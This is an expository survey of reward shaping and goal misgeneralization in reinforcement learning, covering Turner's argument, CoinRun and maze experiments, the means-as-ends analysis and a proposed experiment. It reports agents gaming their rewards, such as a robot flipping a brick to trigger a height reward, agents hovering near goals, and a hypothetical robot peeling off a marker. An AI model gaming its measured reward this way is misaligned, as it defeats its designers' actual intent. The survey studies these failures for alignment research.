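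Alex Turner, who researches how to make AI systems pursue intended goals, argued in 2022 that this view misunderstands the role of reward. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its routines for recognising rubbish, picking it up and dropping it in. The robot may later learn that the reward comes from a button the person presses. In Turner's view, it still has no particular reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened any thoughts about reward.

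Turner accepts that some algorithms provably converge to the policy with the highest return, but notes that the proofs assume very thorough exploration. A real agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. Turner also cites reward shaping as a counterexample to the idea that rewards express what someone ultimately wants, since a designer who rewards a robot for getting halfway to a cup doesn't ultimately want it to stop there.

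The argument suggests how distance rewards could matter, though it isn't specifically about them. An agent rewarded only for arrival gets its first rewards from whatever happened to take it to the goal, perhaps following a wall, while an agent rewarded for progress gets them from anything that brings it closer, perhaps heading for a patch of the goal's colour. Both could end up reaching the goal in every training maze, then behave differently when the walls or colours change. In Q-learning, shaping is equivalent to changing the starting values, so the question is whether those values have a lasting effect on the agent's behaviour.

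### Replies to Turner

The main objection is that an agent that understands where its rewards come from could learn to do whatever it expects to bring reward. This earns as much reward as trying to complete the task, and more whenever the two differ, so training should come to favour it. For example, if a camera measures the distance between a robot's hand and a marker on a cup, a robot that pursues the reward could peel off the marker and hold it instead of reaching for the cup.

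One answer is that training can favour the second robot only if it encounters such opportunities. If the marker never comes loose, both robots receive the same reward. Critics respond that the reward and the task would then have to agree perfectly in practice, which is a very strong condition. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what agents will encounter in training, which a general argument can't settle.

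The argument also depends on the algorithm. Turner later limited it to methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust the policy without a model that predicts the results of actions. An agent that predicts the reward of each available plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction pursues predicted reward by design, and some critics expect the most capable systems to work more like this. People are an ambiguous example, since some become addicted to drugs while others give up their lives to protect someone else.

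Other critics found the argument correct but familiar. They recommend distinguishing what the training algorithm optimises from what the trained policy pursues. The algorithm optimises the return, at least approximately, but finding out what the policy pursues requires experiments.

### Coins, keys and cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this behavior.

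It is somewhat surprising that 2% was enough, because an agent that always runs to the right-hand end still earns about 98% of the possible reward in such training, so changing its behaviour would add little. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that agents can learn the wrong goal when training only approximately maximises the average return. The paper recommends minimising the worst-case regret instead, where regret is the gap between the agent's return and the best achievable return. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust, but they didn't always find the policy that minimises worst-case regret.

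Exact potential-based shaping would not widen the gap between the two CoinRun policies, but it would give feedback earlier. In a level where the coin is not in its usual place, an agent that ran past it would start to lose reward immediately. This might help the agent learn the difference sooner, but only if training includes such levels.

The reward in CoinRun trained the agents' critic and policy networks to track different things, so an observer couldn't read a single goal off the reward. PPO's critic, which estimates returns, gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. A policy that sought those positions would have stayed at the wall, but when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent continued through it all 114 times it got there.

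In another game, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest required a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended goal or offer more frequent signals. If they are right, a distance reward could help by making the intended goal's signal more frequent, but they did not test this.

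The length of training episodes can also affect what an agent pursues. In a game from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents get a reward of 1 for each apple and lose 1 when a monster catches them, and they can pick up shields for protection. Agents trained in 25-step episodes rarely saw a world without monsters, and they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had seen worlds without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained in 200-step episodes.

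Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of Langosco's maze agents. During training, a piece of cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers tried to predict its choice in about 5,000 mazes from three distances:

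- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the point where the routes divide
- the number of steps from that point to the cheese

The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance from the dividing point to the cheese mattered even after controlling for the number of steps. The agent had become sensitive to how close the cheese looked, although it was rewarded only for reaching it.

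They also found 11 channels that tracked the cheese's position, out of 128 at one stage of the network. Changing just one of the 32,768 values at that stage often sent the agent towards a place the researchers chose. Moving the cheese itself redirected the agent more reliably, so the network probably had other ways of tracking its position.

This result is some evidence for the view of Turner, who worked on the study. Going to the corner could not have maximised the training reward, because the cheese could be in any of 25 squares. The agent seems to have learned several tendencies whose strength depends on the situation. But the result only rules out a strict version of the opposing view, in which training always finds a goal that maximises reward. It is consistent with a weaker version, in which training gets near the maximum.

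### The same reward, different goals

Agents can learn different goals even when their rewards are identical. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this preference for colour, but found that changing only the random seed could produce an agent that preferred shape. Researchers comparing two distance rewards therefore need many training runs for each, or they could mistake an effect of the seed for an effect of the reward.

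Earlier training also affects an agent's later behaviour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Some learned one goal and others learned two in succession, with 3 million training steps per goal. Brown and Young then tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects, placing one pair in each maze and recording which object the agent reached first.

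The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. For agents trained without distracting objects, a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Features of the first goal still attracted agents after they had trained on the second, and if the two goals shared a feature, agents learned to value the second goal's other feature much less. However, a model without training order predicted preferences almost as well as one with it, so the order probably has a modest effect overall.

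If shaping works like a different starting point, these results make a lasting effect plausible. They don't establish one, because Brown and Young changed which object earned the reward, a much larger intervention than shaping. They gave every agent a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and −0.1 for each other step.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied a distance reward. A search found no experiments that vary only distance shaping and then test which goal the agent pursues.

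The closest study was *From Sparse to Dense* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which compared a reward for reaching the goal with the same reward plus potential-based shaping, and also tried switching from one to the other during training. The potential was a constant minus the distance to the goal. The published algorithm does not set the potential to zero when an episode ends, so the two rewards may not have had exactly the same optimal policies.

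In a first-person maze with new wall textures, agents that switched from sparse to shaped rewards did best. In a cross-shaped maze with three goals, one of them new, agents trained with only sparse or only shaped rewards scored almost the same on the hardest goal, 57.3 and 57.5. Agents that switched from sparse to shaped rewards scored between 57.6 and 63.6, depending on when they switched. In another maze, agents trained with shaped rewards throughout took more direct paths and explored less than the others.

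The timing of a distance reward can affect how well agents cope with changes. But success scores don't distinguish an agent that is lost from one that is heading competently for the wrong place. *SA-VLA* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that dense rewards made training faster and steadier for a robot model facing altered spatial layouts, but it didn't test which goal the model pursued when two possible goals conflicted.

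CoinRun would be a good environment for testing whether distance rewards change the goals agents learn. Researchers could train one group of agents with the coin reward alone and another with exact shaping based on the distance to the coin, using many seeds and placing the coin randomly in a small share of levels. They could then move the coin and count how often each group ran past it. A clear difference would be evidence that rewards with the same optimal policies can lead agents to learn different goals. If there were no difference, there would be less reason to worry about shaping, though it might still matter in other tasks.

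### When being close pays better than arriving

Even in familiar situations, an agent can also stop short of the goal because its reward favours doing so. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that very little reward can be enough to cause this.

The example has three states: an ordinary state with reward 0, a means with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward M. An agent that tries to leave the ordinary state reaches the means with a small probability ε at each step. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which sends it back to the ordinary state. The process never ends, and the agent maximises its average reward per step.

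Suppose M = 100 and ε = 0.01. A full round takes 102 steps on average: 100 in the ordinary state, one at the means and one at the goal. Now suppose a designer changes the reward for the means from −1 to 5, a twentieth of the reward for the goal:

| Behaviour | Average under the true reward | Average under the changed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going round to the goal | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay at the means | −1 | 5 |

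The optimal policy for the changed reward is the worst possible policy for the true one. If the ordinary state is still worth 0, staying at the means is optimal whenever the means earns more than

ε·M/(1+ε)

which is about 0.99 here. A reward 1% as large as the one for the goal is enough.

The example carries over because closeness is a means to arrival. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 100 for reaching a customer's door, then waits about 100 steps for its next parcel. If it also earns 1 for every step it spends just outside a door with a parcel, it gets a higher average reward by standing there forever than by making deliveries. When an episode ends at the goal, the discount factor determines how much hovering is worth, but here the comparison depends on how long the robot must wait before it can earn the delivery reward again.

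Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make a task vulnerable. The agent can't return often to states with high reward, and it can easily remain in states that lead to high reward but give much less reward than average. A drone that has to hover at a point doesn't meet the first condition, because it can stay at the goal and keep receiving reward. The researchers generalised these conditions from one small example and leave a broader theorem to future work.

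They also prove a result about mixing the true reward with the value of each state, which measures how good the agent's prospects are from there. The mixed reward is

(1−β)·reward + β·value

where β is the share given to value. However small this share is, staying at the means becomes optimal if M is large enough and ε small enough. Yet this same value makes an excellent shaping potential, which without discounting would earn an agent nothing extra for staying at the means.

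A reward can include closeness to a goal without anyone adding it deliberately. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, they may prefer the one that leaves the agent better placed. A standard method for learning rewards from such comparisons then rewards the agent simply for being well placed. Marklund and colleagues cite an agent trained this way on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. It had to pass a ladder to get a key and finish the level, but it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. In another game, Private Eye, an agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. Marklund and colleagues think the learned reward gave credit for almost catching the suspect.

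### The block that the robot flipped

A hand-written reward for height caused a similar failure. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) describes a simulated three-fingered robot arm that had to pick up a red Lego brick and stack it on another. Stacking requires reaching, grasping and placing, so the designers added rewards for the earlier stages. One was a fixed reward when the red brick's bottom face was more than 3 centimetres up, which they took as a sign that the arm had lifted the brick.

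The agent raised the bottom face by flipping the brick over, without the difficult work of picking it up and placing it on the other brick (DeepMind, 2020).

The CoinRun agents had a correct reward but earned less of it when the coin moved. The stacking agent earned its extra reward as the designers had written it, but they had mistakenly used the height of one face of the brick to measure lifting. If they had used that height as a potential, set to zero at the end of the episode, flipping the brick would have earned no net reward.
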